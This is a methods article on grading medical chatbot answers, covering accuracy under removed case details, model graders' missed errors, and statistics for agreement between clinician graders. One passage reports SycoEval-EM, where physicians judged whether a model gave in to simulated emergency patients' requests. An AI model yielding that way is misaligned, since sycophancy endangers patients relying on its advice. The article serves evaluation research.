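Exam questions are a poor test of whether a model asks for missing information, because they usually contain everything needed to answer them. In *CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, 2026), clinicians prepared five versions of each of 40 rare cases, removing more detail each time. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the model whose answers the endocrinologist graded, tried to diagnose every version. Two physicians and two senior clinical interns worked in pairs and scored the answers on seven criteria, which produced 5,600 scores.

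The paper gives the accuracy for the first and last versions. The figures in between follow from the failure rates it reports.

| Version of the case | GPT-4o-mini | HuatuoGPT-o1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full case | 95.0% | 77.5% |
| Name of the diagnosis removed | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| Strongest clue also removed | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Two strongest clues removed | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Most major clues removed or made vague | 32.5% | 22.5% |

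GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95.0% to 32.5%, but that drop exaggerates the effect of missing clinical information. The full case includes the name of the diagnosis, so a model could get it right by copying. When the clinicians removed only the name, accuracy fell to 65.0%. The further fall from 65.0% to 32.5% is a fairer measure of the effect, and it is still large.

No doctors tried the shortened cases, so nobody knows how much of the same drop they would have shown. Without the decisive clue, the best response may be to say which test is needed. A model that did so without naming the disease would have counted as wrong, even though it avoided the last of the eight listed errors. To test for that error, graders need to know what was removed and give credit for asking about it.

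M. and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for the correct diagnosis. They found it in the reasoning behind 59 of GPT-4o-mini's 86 wrong answers and 44 of HuatuoGPT-o1-8B's 100. They take this as a sign that the models often had the right answer and failed to commit to it. But the prompt asked for three to five possible diagnoses, so the model may have listed the right one only as a possibility and then ruled it out. A grader would have to read why the model rejected it, because the cause could be a missed fact in one answer and a misread result in another.

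These failures were hard to detect from the writing. On the vaguest version of the cases, the average diagnosis score was 0.45 out of 1, but GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.88 for communication.

Model graders missed some kinds of error more often than others. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the correct diagnosis along with answers that human graders had failed. It passed only 15.5% of the answers with a wrong diagnosis, but 97.0% of those that had failed for poor reasoning about alternative diagnoses. A team that used it to sort errors would find most of the wrong diagnoses but miss nearly all of the poor reasoning about alternatives.

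### Whether graders agree on the category

Few studies have measured whether clinicians put the same error in the same category. More have measured whether they agree that there is an error at all, which they must do before they can agree on its category. Even that can be difficult. In the Penda Health study, two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and the kappas for whether a visit contained an error were only 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

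Practising physicians agreed more closely in *MedPRMBench* (2026), which asked them to find the faulty steps in medical reasoning. Their kappa was 0.69 over 5,763 steps. Smaller passages may be easier to judge than whole visits. However, the physicians were reviewing labels that software had already proposed, so two who accepted the same label would agree without having found the error themselves.

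The most direct medical evidence on categories comes from *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), for which two graduate students in clinical medicine independently sorted 500 pieces of medical reasoning into three types of failure, with a kappa of 0.61. The sample included extra borderline cases, so agreement on ordinary ones might be higher. Most of the disagreements were over the boundary between two of the types. With eight categories there are many more boundaries to disagree about, and experienced specialists might draw them differently.

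Beesetty's mathematical study shows that agreement on categories can be much lower than agreement on answers. The model grader and native speakers of the eleven languages agreed almost perfectly on which answers were right, with a kappa of 0.93, but the kappa was only 0.09 for whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse. A second group of native speakers agreed with the first on this category with a kappa of 0.66, excluding answers they found unclear, so people could apply it fairly consistently.

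The gap arose mainly because the people's instructions had a narrower definition and an example. When Beesetty gave the same model grader those instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64. Clinicians given only a list of labels might disagree for the same reason, so each category should come with its rule and at least one example.

Part of the disagreement came from a faulty question. The Bengali and Chinese translations of one problem had lost a clause, so the answer key no longer matched the question. Models that correctly solved the problem as translated were marked down for faulty reasoning. If the same error category keeps turning up on one case, the team should check the case and its answer key before attributing the errors to the model.

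A small team can test its categories before using them. Two graders separately sort the same 20 or 30 errors, taken from comments on the practice answers or from comments in an earlier study, and then check which labels they confused. If one keeps writing "failed recall" where the other writes "incomplete reasoning", they can rewrite the rule and try again on new errors. If that doesn't help, they should merge the two categories. If the final results contain only a dozen errors, percentages for each category would mean very little, and the team would do better to print the whole list with the passages the graders marked.

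## Calculating agreement between graders

Once at least two doctors have scored the same answers, or sorted the same errors, researchers can calculate how closely the doctors agree. Several statistics measure this, and they can give very different results for the same scores. Suppose grader A scores four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and grader B scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically, but B always scores one point higher.

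| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 100% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |
| ICC for absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| ICC for consistency | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

All seven results are correct, and which one matters depends on what the scores are for. If a hospital only wants to rank the answers, B's leniency does no harm. If it wants to use every answer that scores at least 4, it would use one answer based on A's scores and two based on B's.

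### Exact agreement and Cohen's kappa

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same score. With three or more graders, researchers can calculate it for each pair and take the average. The result is easy to understand, but a 3 against a 4 counts the same as a 1 against a 5. It also includes agreement that would happen by chance. If two graders each give a 4 to 80% of answers and a 5 to the rest, choosing at random, they will agree on 68% of answers on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

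Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, introduced kappa to correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is found by multiplying, for each possible score, the share of answers that got it from A by the share that got it from B, then adding up the results. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and negative when the graders agree less often than they would by chance. In the example, each grader gave a quarter of the answers a 2, a quarter a 3 and a quarter a 4. Chance agreement is 3 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.19, so kappa is (0 − 0.19) ÷ (1 − 0.19) = −0.23.

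This version of kappa suits labels that have no order, such as failure categories, and yes/no decisions, such as whether to raise a safety flag. A related statistic, Fleiss' kappa, works for more than two graders. Neither is a good choice for a five-point scale, because both count a one-point difference as a complete disagreement.

### When nearly every answer passes

Kappa also depends heavily on how evenly the graders use the categories. Suppose two graders judge two sets of 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. In each set they agree on 90 answers, and each grader accepts 5 of the other 10 that the other grader rejects.

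| | Balanced set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say acceptable | 45 | 88 |
| Both say unacceptable | 45 | 2 |
| Only A says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says acceptable | 5 | 5 |
| Exact agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each grader accepts 50 answers. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided set, each grader accepts 93, and chance agreement rises to 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87. This leaves little room for agreement beyond chance, and kappa is only (0.90 − 0.87) ÷ 0.13 = 0.23.

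Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, describe the resulting estimates as biased. But the low kappa does reflect disagreement about which answers to reject, which would matter to a hospital that relied on these graders to catch dangerous answers. In the lopsided set, each grader rejected seven answers, but only two of those were the same. When one grader rejected an answer, the other did so only 29% of the time, compared with 90% in the balanced set.

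The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as an alternative that is less sensitive to lopsided scores. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two categories, the estimate is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of answers that the graders accept. Chance agreement is then 0.50 for the balanced set and 0.13 for the lopsided one, so AC1 is 0.80 for the balanced set and 0.89 for the lopsided one.

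Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn that AC1 and kappa are not comparable and that the usual verbal labels for kappa do not apply to AC1. The choice of coefficient can make the same graders look better or worse. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of how clinicians diagnose personality disorders, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.57 and an AC1 of 0.76 for the same diagnosis. The four counts in the table give more information than either coefficient and take up little space.

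Kappa can still be high when most answers get the same score, if graders pick out the same few bad ones. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had five specialists in kidney disease, hormones or diabetes judge 252 chatbot answers to patients' questions about diabetic kidney disease. A majority considered 30 answers (12%) potentially unsafe, and Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.85. If individual specialists called answers unsafe about as often as the majority did, chance agreement was about 79%, so pairs of specialists must have agreed on about 97% of the answers on average.

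A few disagreements can change kappa a lot when one category is rare. The 95% confidence interval, or the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 0.68 to 0.92 for the balanced set and about −0.09 to 0.56 for the lopsided set. In a 2026 comparison of four chatbots, two graders judged whether answers contained invented facts or references. The supplementary tables show that they agreed on 95% of the answers at first and on 80% when they repeated the task a week later, while kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.38. The figures fit a sample of 20 answers, in which case three extra disagreements account for the whole drop.

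### Giving credit for near misses

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced the weighted form of the statistic. On a 1-to-5 scale, researchers often square the difference between the two scores. A one-point difference then counts as 1, a two-point difference as 4 and a four-point difference as 16. The result is quadratic weighted kappa:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same answer) ÷ (average squared difference expected by chance)

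In the four-answer example, the graders differ by one point on every answer, so the average squared difference is 1. Pairing each of A's scores with each of B's gives 16 pairs, and their average squared difference, 3.5, is the chance figure. Weighted kappa is 1 − 1 ÷ 3.5 = 0.71.

With linear weights, which use the difference without squaring it, the same scores give a weighted kappa of 1 − 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33. If a paper reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights, the value for these scores could therefore be either 0.71 or 0.33.

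One-point differences reduce quadratic weighted kappa very little, so it can be high even when graders often give different scores. In the chatbot comparison with the repeated gradings, two graders also scored how appropriate the recommended management was. In the second round they gave the same score to only 50% of the answers, but the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76. That level of agreement is good enough for separating strong answers from weak ones, but less adequate if an answer needs a 4 to pass, since a one-point difference can then change the decision.

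### The intraclass correlation

The ICC works for any number of graders. It divides the variation in scores into three parts:

- **Answers:** some answers are better than others.
- **Graders:** some graders are more severe than others.
- **Residual:** a grader likes or dislikes a particular answer more than colleagues do, or is simply inconsistent.

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass correlations*, gave guidelines for choosing among six forms of the ICC, and later statisticians extended the list to ten. Much of the difference comes down to which kinds of variation count as error. For the score of a single grader, the two most useful forms are:

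ICC for absolute agreement = answers ÷ (answers + graders + residual)

ICC for consistency = answers ÷ (answers + residual)

In the four-answer example, the answers' average scores are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.67. The two graders' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, which have a variance of 0.5. The residual variance is zero because B always scores one point higher than A. The ICC for absolute agreement is therefore 1.67 ÷ (1.67 + 0.5) = 0.77, and the ICC for consistency is 1.67 ÷ 1.67 = 1.00. Real scores nearly always have some residual variation, which slightly inflates the other two variances, and statistical software corrects for this.

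The ICC for absolute agreement measures almost the same thing as quadratic weighted kappa, so reporting both for the same two graders adds little. The ICC (0.77) is higher than weighted kappa (0.71) here mainly because there are only four answers. With 100 answers in the same pattern, the ICC would be 0.72 and weighted kappa would still be 0.71.

Comparing the two forms of the ICC is more useful. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a consistency ICC well above the agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between graders. If this gap appears after a practice round, one grader is probably applying the scale more strictly than the others. If both ICCs are low, the graders disagree about which answers are better, and the team should find out why before it grades anything else.

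Which form to report depends on how people will use the scores. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) recommends absolute agreement when scores are compared with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark, and consistency when only relative positions matter. Consistency is a fair choice for ranking models if every grader scores every answer, because a severe grader then lowers all the models' scores equally. If graders score different answers, as in MedHELM, severity can also affect the ranking, and the guidelines count part of it as error even in the consistency form. Absolute agreement is usually the safer figure because most medical studies report average scores, and readers will take an average of 4 to mean what the anchor for 4 describes.

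The ICC and quadratic weighted kappa both treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which an ordinal scale doesn't guarantee. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

To calculate Krippendorff's alpha, researchers can define disagreement to suit unordered labels, ordered scores or scores with equal steps. They work out how much disagreement to expect by chance from all the graders' scores pooled together. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between scores, alpha for the four-answer example is 0.71. Alpha works even when some scores are missing, so it suits large projects in which each doctor grades only some of the answers. Its drawback, according to Geijer and colleagues, is that it doesn't separate a systematic difference between graders from random error.

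| What the graders produce | Suitable statistic |
|---|---|
| Yes/no decisions or error categories, two graders | Cohen's kappa, with the counts |
| Yes/no decisions or error categories, more than two graders | Fleiss' kappa, with the counts |
| Scores from 1 to 5, two graders | Quadratic weighted kappa or ICC |
| Scores from 1 to 5, more than two graders | ICC |
| Scores or categories with gaps in the table | Krippendorff's alpha |

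### One grader or the average of five

Every form of the ICC described so far has two versions, one for the score of a single grader and one for the average of several. Averaging the scores of k graders divides the error by k:

ICC for the average of k graders = answers ÷ (answers + (graders + residual) ÷ k)

In the kidney disease study, the specialists scored each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. The ICC for one specialist was 0.647, so real differences between answers made up 64.7% of the variation in scores and error made up the other 35.3%. Averaging five specialists' scores divides the error by five, from 35.3 to 7.06. The ICC for the average is 64.7 ÷ (64.7 + 7.06) = 0.902, the figure Yu and colleagues report.

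The Spearman-Brown formula does the same in one step:

ICC for k graders = k × ICC for one ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ICC for one)

Here that is 5 × 0.647 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 ÷ 3.588 = 0.902. The formula can also help a team decide how many graders to recruit. Starting from the same 0.647, it gives:

| Number of graders averaged | ICC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

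The second and third graders improve the average much more than the ninth and tenth.

Yu and colleagues report both versions with their intervals. They compared the chatbots on the average of five scores, so 0.902 is the right figure for those comparisons. For a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each answer, the right figure is the single-grader one, 0.647. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, likewise recommend reporting the single-grader version when one person's score will be the basis of the actual measurement, even if several people took part in the reliability study.

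The average of enough graders' scores looks reliable however poorly the individual graders agree. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, a study outside medicine, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The ICC was 0.31 for a single person's ratings and 0.99 for the average of all 265.

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) asked three oral surgeons to score answers to 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer. Some of the systems could look things up in the guideline. Before a second round of scoring, the researchers removed citations from the answers to hide which ones came from these systems, but the surgeons still identified them correctly 98.5% of the time. In that round, one system with access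 to the guideline had an average accuracy score of 4.78, up from 3.80 in the first. Vollmer and colleagues think the rise fits a bias towards answers that the surgeons expected to be better. The ICC in the second round was 0.965, but if all three surgeons raise their scores for the same answers because of the same expectation, the ICC counts the rise as a real difference between answers.

### How reporting choices change the impression

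For the first round of scoring in the mouth cancer study, Vollmer and colleagues report only the averaged ICC for three graders. It was 0.959 for accuracy, 0.968 for comprehensiveness and 0.737 for clarity. Readers can recover the single-grader figures by turning the Spearman-Brown formula round:

ICC for one = ICC for k ÷ (k − (k − 1) × ICC for k)

For accuracy the result is 0.89, which is still high. For clarity it is 0.737 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.737) = 0.48. The paper calls the agreement on clarity "good", although 0.737 is only "moderate" by the thresholds the researchers set in advance, and 0.48 would be "poor".

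The ICC for clarity was low partly because the answers hardly differed, as was also the case with the hand surgeons who graded GPT-4o. All six systems averaged between 4.76 and 4.92 out of 5. Calculated from the published ICCs and the spread of the scores, a single surgeon's typical error was about 0.3 points on clarity and 0.4 points on accuracy. Measured in points, the surgeons therefore agreed slightly better on clarity than on accuracy, even though the ICC for clarity was much lower.

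This is a reason not to rank studies by their ICCs. A team can also raise its own ICC by including some obviously terrible answers. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied samples and at least three graders, but the variety should resemble what the graders will see in practice. If the small hospital team adds answers with planted errors, as in the protocol described earlier, it should leave them out when it calculates agreement.

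Merging points on the scale can also change the calculated agreement. In *LLM evaluation for thyroid nodule assessment*, Dai, Xi and colleagues (2025) had a thyroid surgeon and an endocrinologist score three models' advice on 63 thyroid nodules. The two doctors used a five-point scale for five criteria, such as patient safety. Before calculating quadratic weighted kappa, the researchers merged scores of 1 and 2 into "low" and 4 and 5 into "high", and kept 3 as "medium".

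Merging scores in the same way in the four-answer example raises exact agreement from 0% to 50%, although the graders' original scores haven't changed. Weighted kappa barely moves, from 0.71 to 0.69. Merging probably had a larger effect in the thyroid study, because most scores were 4 or 5 and merging made them identical. When the model DeepSeek-R1 applied a Chinese guideline, the surgeon's scores averaged 4.66 across the five criteria and the endocrinologist's averaged 4.26. The paper's abstract gives the endocrinologist's average as 4.63, which makes the gap look like 0.03 instead of 0.40.

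After the merging, about 95% of the ratings for DeepSeek-R1 were "high", and weighted kappa was −0.017 with the Chinese guideline and −0.022 with an American one. Dai and colleagues attribute the low values to the lack of variation and still see strong agreement between the doctors. They are partly right, because two graders who each rated 95% of answers "high" at random would agree on about 90% of them, so kappa can be near zero even when both doctors rate the model highly. But a kappa near zero also means that when one doctor gave a lower rating, the other usually didn't give one to the same answer.

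### What "substantial" means

Many papers describe these figures in words. For kappa, they usually follow a scheme that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These boundaries are conventions, so gradings with kappas of 0.60 and 0.61 get different labels even though their agreement is nearly the same.

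Papers don't apply the labels for kappa values consistently. Yu and colleagues call their kappa of 0.854 "substantial", though it is "almost perfect" under the usual scheme. Dai and colleagues report average weighted kappas of 0.277 and 0.267 for the two guidelines, and call the agreement "fair", then "moderate" two sentences later.

Researchers label ICC values differently. Koo and Li suggest "poor" below 0.5, "moderate" up to 0.75, "good" up to 0.9 and "excellent" above that, but note that "there are no standard values for acceptable reliability using ICC". *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography* follows a textbook that calls 0.40 to 0.75 "fair or good" and anything higher "excellent". An ICC of 0.45 is therefore "poor" on the first scale and "fair or good" on the second.

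Koo and Li also apply their labels to the confidence interval instead of the single estimate. They would call the averaged ICC of 0.902 in the kidney disease study "good to excellent" because its interval runs from 0.881 to 0.920, although the estimate itself falls in the excellent range.

The choice of statistic can matter more than the choice of labels. Ten Hove and colleagues note that the label for agreement in a single dataset can range from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient, and that researchers could search for the coefficient that suits them. Researchers can prevent this by choosing the statistic and recording their choice before grading starts.

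Even when correctly applied, a label such as "substantial" doesn't show whether the agreement is good enough for a particular use. The balanced set of 100 answers has a kappa of 0.80, the top of the "substantial" range, yet the graders gave opposite verdicts on 10 answers. That much disagreement may be tolerable when comparing two models' pass rates over hundreds of answers, but it would be worrying if one doctor's verdict decided whether a patient saw a particular piece of advice.

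### What to publish

The most useful thing a study can publish is the full score table, with a row for each answer and a column for each grader. Readers can use it to calculate any of these statistics, spot a harsh grader and find the answers that graders disagreed on. If the researchers can't share the table, they can publish a grid for each pair of graders that counts every combination of scores, such as how often one gave a 3 and the other a 4.

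Exact agreement and agreement within one point should come next, because clinicians can understand both without knowing statistics. A chance-corrected figure such as kappa or the ICC should follow, with its 95% confidence interval. The interval matters most in small studies. If three graders score 40 answers and the single-grader ICC is 0.65, the interval will run from roughly 0.5 to 0.8, which is barely moderate to good on Koo and Li's scale.

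Researchers also have to report which version of the statistic they used. For kappa, this includes the weights and whether they merged any points on the scale. For the ICC, Koo and Li ask for the software, the statistical model, whether the figure is for one grader or an average, and whether it measures agreement or consistency. Researchers often leave out these details. According to *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, none of the studies that used the ICC correctly said which version it was.

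Finally, agreement should be calculated from the scores graders gave independently, before any discussion or adjudication. The kidney disease specialists discussed their differences only on 30 practice answers. They then scored the 252 study answers separately, and the researchers locked those scores before combining them.

For the small hospital team, with invented results, the whole statement could be as short as this:

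Three graders independently scored 40 answers from 1 to 5. On average, a pair of graders gave the same score on 55% of the answers and were within one point of each other on 93%. The ICC for a single grader (two-way random effects, absolute agreement) was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.76. These figures use the scores the graders gave before they saw the answer key or discussed any answer. The supplement contains every score.

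## How far clinicians agree, and why they differ

Published ICCs vary widely, and the invented hospital team's 0.62 would fall in the middle. In *MedHELM*, the broad set of medical tests, the ICC between clinicians was 0.43. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored six models' answers to 30 cases in English and Polish, with an ICC of 0.97.

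The real gap is wider, because the MedHELM figure of 0.43 is for the average of two clinicians' scores, after the researchers rescaled the scores to remove differences in how harshly each clinician graded. The Spearman-Brown formula converts it to about 0.27 for one clinician. The 0.43 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.59. The clinicians graded only 56 answers, and the researchers averaged the ICCs of every pair of clinicians who had graded at least two of the same answers.

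The graders had very different tasks. The MedHELM clinicians came from various specialties and scored clinical notes and replies to patients from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The physicians in the Polish study counted points against a key written for each case. A model had to propose three diagnoses, each of which could earn 1 point for being plausible and up to 2 each for the evidence for it, the evidence against it and the tests needed to confirm it. The final diagnosis was worth 2 points and the decision about hospital admission 1, for a total of 24.

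Even with that key, the two physicians gave different totals to 125 of the 360 answers. Most differed by one or two points, but 18 differed by three to eight, and a third physician settled those.

Agreement also varied widely between two other studies. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two specialists scored 180 answers to patients' questions about sexually transmitted infections. The ICC for a single grader ranged from 0.79 for accuracy to 0.95 for actionability (whether the answer gives practical next steps), and the specialists never differed by more than one point. In *Intelligence without intuition* (Knauer, Kalmring and Rodner, 2026), five physiotherapists scored three models' reasoning about low-back pain from 0 to 10. The ICC was only 0.12 for the average of all five graders and about 0.03 for a single grader.

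| Study | Graders | What they scored | ICC for one grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knauer and colleagues | Five physiotherapists | Five ratings from 0 to 10, without an answer key | about 0.03 |
| *MedHELM* | 20 clinicians, at least two per answer | Average of three ratings from 1 to 5 | about 0.27 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two specialists | Six ratings from 1 to 5, with reference points for each question | 0.79–0.95 |
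| Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues | Two physicians | Total out of 24, with a key for each case | 0.97 |

The slightly different forms of the ICC used in the studies cannot explain a gap this large. Other explanations worth testing are whether graders had detailed answer keys, exactly what question they were asked, how much the answers varied in quality, and how many graders there were and how they had trained.

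### Answer keys and specific questions

In both studies with high agreement, the graders were told what a correct answer should contain. Zhang and colleagues took reference points for every question from American treatment guidelines, described each score on the scale, and gave examples of stigmatising language. The physiotherapists relied on their professional judgement, and some told the researchers that the instructions were unclear.

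More detailed guidance did not always improve agreement. The physiotherapists had the most detailed guidance for "conceptual reasoning", which covers forming a hypothesis and justifying tests and treatments. Yet they agreed on it least of all (ICC 0.00), and one of the five left it blank throughout. The guidance came from an established tool that grades reasoning from "beginner" to "proficient", but it could not specify what good reasoning about a particular patient's back pain would look like. Knauer and colleagues suspect that the disagreement partly reflects a lack of consensus among physiotherapists about how to manage the condition.

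Comparisons within one study are better evidence, because the same graders rate the same answers on each measure. In the diabetic kidney disease study by Yu and colleagues, the five specialists had single-grader ICCs of 0.84 to 0.86 on three established instruments for assessing health information, but 0.65 on their own ratings of accuracy and 0.55 on empathy.

In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants answered several yes/no questions about the same cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for whether a human or a model had written the answer, 0.42 for whether the answer was hazardous, and −0.03 for whether it would have influenced their own decision. The negative figure is an extreme case of the kappa paradox, since all the consultants gave the same judgement in 91.7% of cases. The middling kappa for hazards may have a similar cause, but we can't tell without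 the counts of yes and no answers.

Agreement can be very high when graders only have to recognise an event. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient's request, with a kappa of 0.94. The model gave in about 45% of the time, which avoids the problem of lopsided scores. Questions that sound factual can still require judgement. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), physicians judged whether a summary contained a particular fact, and the kappa between one physician and the majority of seven was 0.67.

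### How much the answers differ

The ICC also depends on how much the answers vary, as the clarity scores in the mouth cancer study showed. The differences reported in the Polish study suggest that one physician's typical error was roughly 0.9 points. With an error of that size, the ICC would be 25 ÷ (25 + 0.81) = 0.97 if the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, but 1 ÷ (1 + 0.81) = 0.55 if the standard deviation were 1 point.

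The answers in that study varied widely, with GPT-5 averaging about 19 points and Bielik, a Polish model, about 11. A hospital choosing between two strong models could get a much lower ICC with the same physicians and the same key, because the models' scores would probably be closer together.

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' scores from seven studies, including the one by Brodeur and colleagues. Two of their datasets show how the choice of statistic can reverse a comparison.

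| Task | Share of scores close together | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of diagnoses for difficult published cases | 92% within one point on a scale from 0 to 5 | 0.68 |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% within a tenth of the 19-point maximum | 0.92 |

On the diagnosis lists, the physicians' scores averaged 88% of the maximum and so varied little, which tends to lower kappa. Scores probably varied more on the 19-point scale, and kappa was higher there because the physicians separated good answers from bad ones, even though a third of their scores were about two or more points apart.

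Variation among answers cannot be the whole explanation, because specialists in the sexual-health study reached high ICCs with little of it. Each model's median score was between 4 and 5 on every criterion. The ICCs were high because the specialists rarely disagreed. Their scores matched 95% of the time for accuracy and 86% for completeness. Both criteria still had an ICC of 0.79, because the accuracy scores varied less and each disagreement therefore lowered the ICC more.

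Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the answers. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a set of Chinese medical tests, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 yes/no decisions about the same answers from 11 models. Their agreement, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 across the models. Macro F1 gives equal weight to the criteria an answer meets and those it fails, and equals 1 when the groups match perfectly. Agreement was below 0.6 on 5–7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A team that measures agreement on one model's answers should therefore check it again before grading another's.

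### The number of graders and their training

The two studies with the highest agreement each had only two graders. Two physicians may share habits that a larger panel would not, so the ICC of 0.97 might fall with different graders. But larger panels can also agree well, as the six endocrinologists who graded answers about adrenal growths did. Graders who work together can still disagree, as the five physiotherapists did even though they all taught at the same university.

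The evidence on whether training improves agreement is weak. The specialists in the sexual-health study practised on only three answers. In *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers had five hours of training before they sorted chatbots' advice on sciatica into four categories, such as "should do" and "do not do". Kappa ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, depending on the chatbot, but each chatbot answered only nine questions, so much of that range could be chance. None of these studies had trained and untrained clinicians grade the same answers, so they don't show how much training contributed to agreement.

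More experienced clinicians do not reliably agree more with each other. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of how German hospital pharmacists rate the importance of their colleagues' interventions, agreement was poor among 79 pharmacists and even lower among the 31 with at least ten years' experience.

The best-supported explanation for the gap between 0.27 and 0.97 is therefore that the Polish study used narrower questions and supplied the answers, and that the wide variation among its models raised its figure further.

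### Sixty thousand yes/no judgements

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, has enough data to study why physicians disagree. Its developers attributed disagreement to many things, including ambiguous criteria and differences in physicians' specialties and risk tolerance, but did not measure how much each mattered. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to measure this in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians.

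For each judgement, a physician read a conversation, a model's response and one criterion, and decided whether the response met the criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion had exactly two graders. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

Borgohain and Mariathas first divided up the variance in the yes/no labels:

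| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small because few physicians were much more lenient than others. Removing the seven most unusual physicians' votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained only 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and mattered more for whether a response passed.

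Medical specialty explained little of the disagreement. The disagreement rate was 20.8% in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine, and none of the 300 pairwise comparisons between specialties was statistically significant. Physicians also seemed to disagree just as often when grading in their own field, but that test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the conversations that physician had graded.

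Disagreement was most common on middling answers. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of items in the group where fewer than half the judgements were favourable, but on only 1.9% in the group where nearly all were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when two physicians split one to one, the pass rate is 50% by definition. Borgohain and Mariathas reduced this problem by leaving each item out of its own quality measure. Quality still explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which is a small effect.

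Even a statistical model that combined the length of the response, the wording of the criterion and other visible features could barely predict which items clinicians would disagree on. Given one disputed item and one undisputed item, it would identify the disputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Missing information and real uncertainty

In a separate exercise, physicians labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty each contained.

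| Conversation | Items with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06), and the rate of disagreement slightly more than doubled. Real medical uncertainty multiplied the odds by 1.01 (interval 0.82 to 1.25), so it had no detectable effect, though a modest one is possible.

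If the case of the woman with high calcium left out her parathyroid hormone level, for example, one doctor might accept primary hyperparathyroidism as the most likely diagnosis, while another might fail any answer that named a disease before asking for the test. They would disagree because they made different assumptions about the missing information. When medicine has no settled answer, however, both doctors may know this and agree that a good response should state it.

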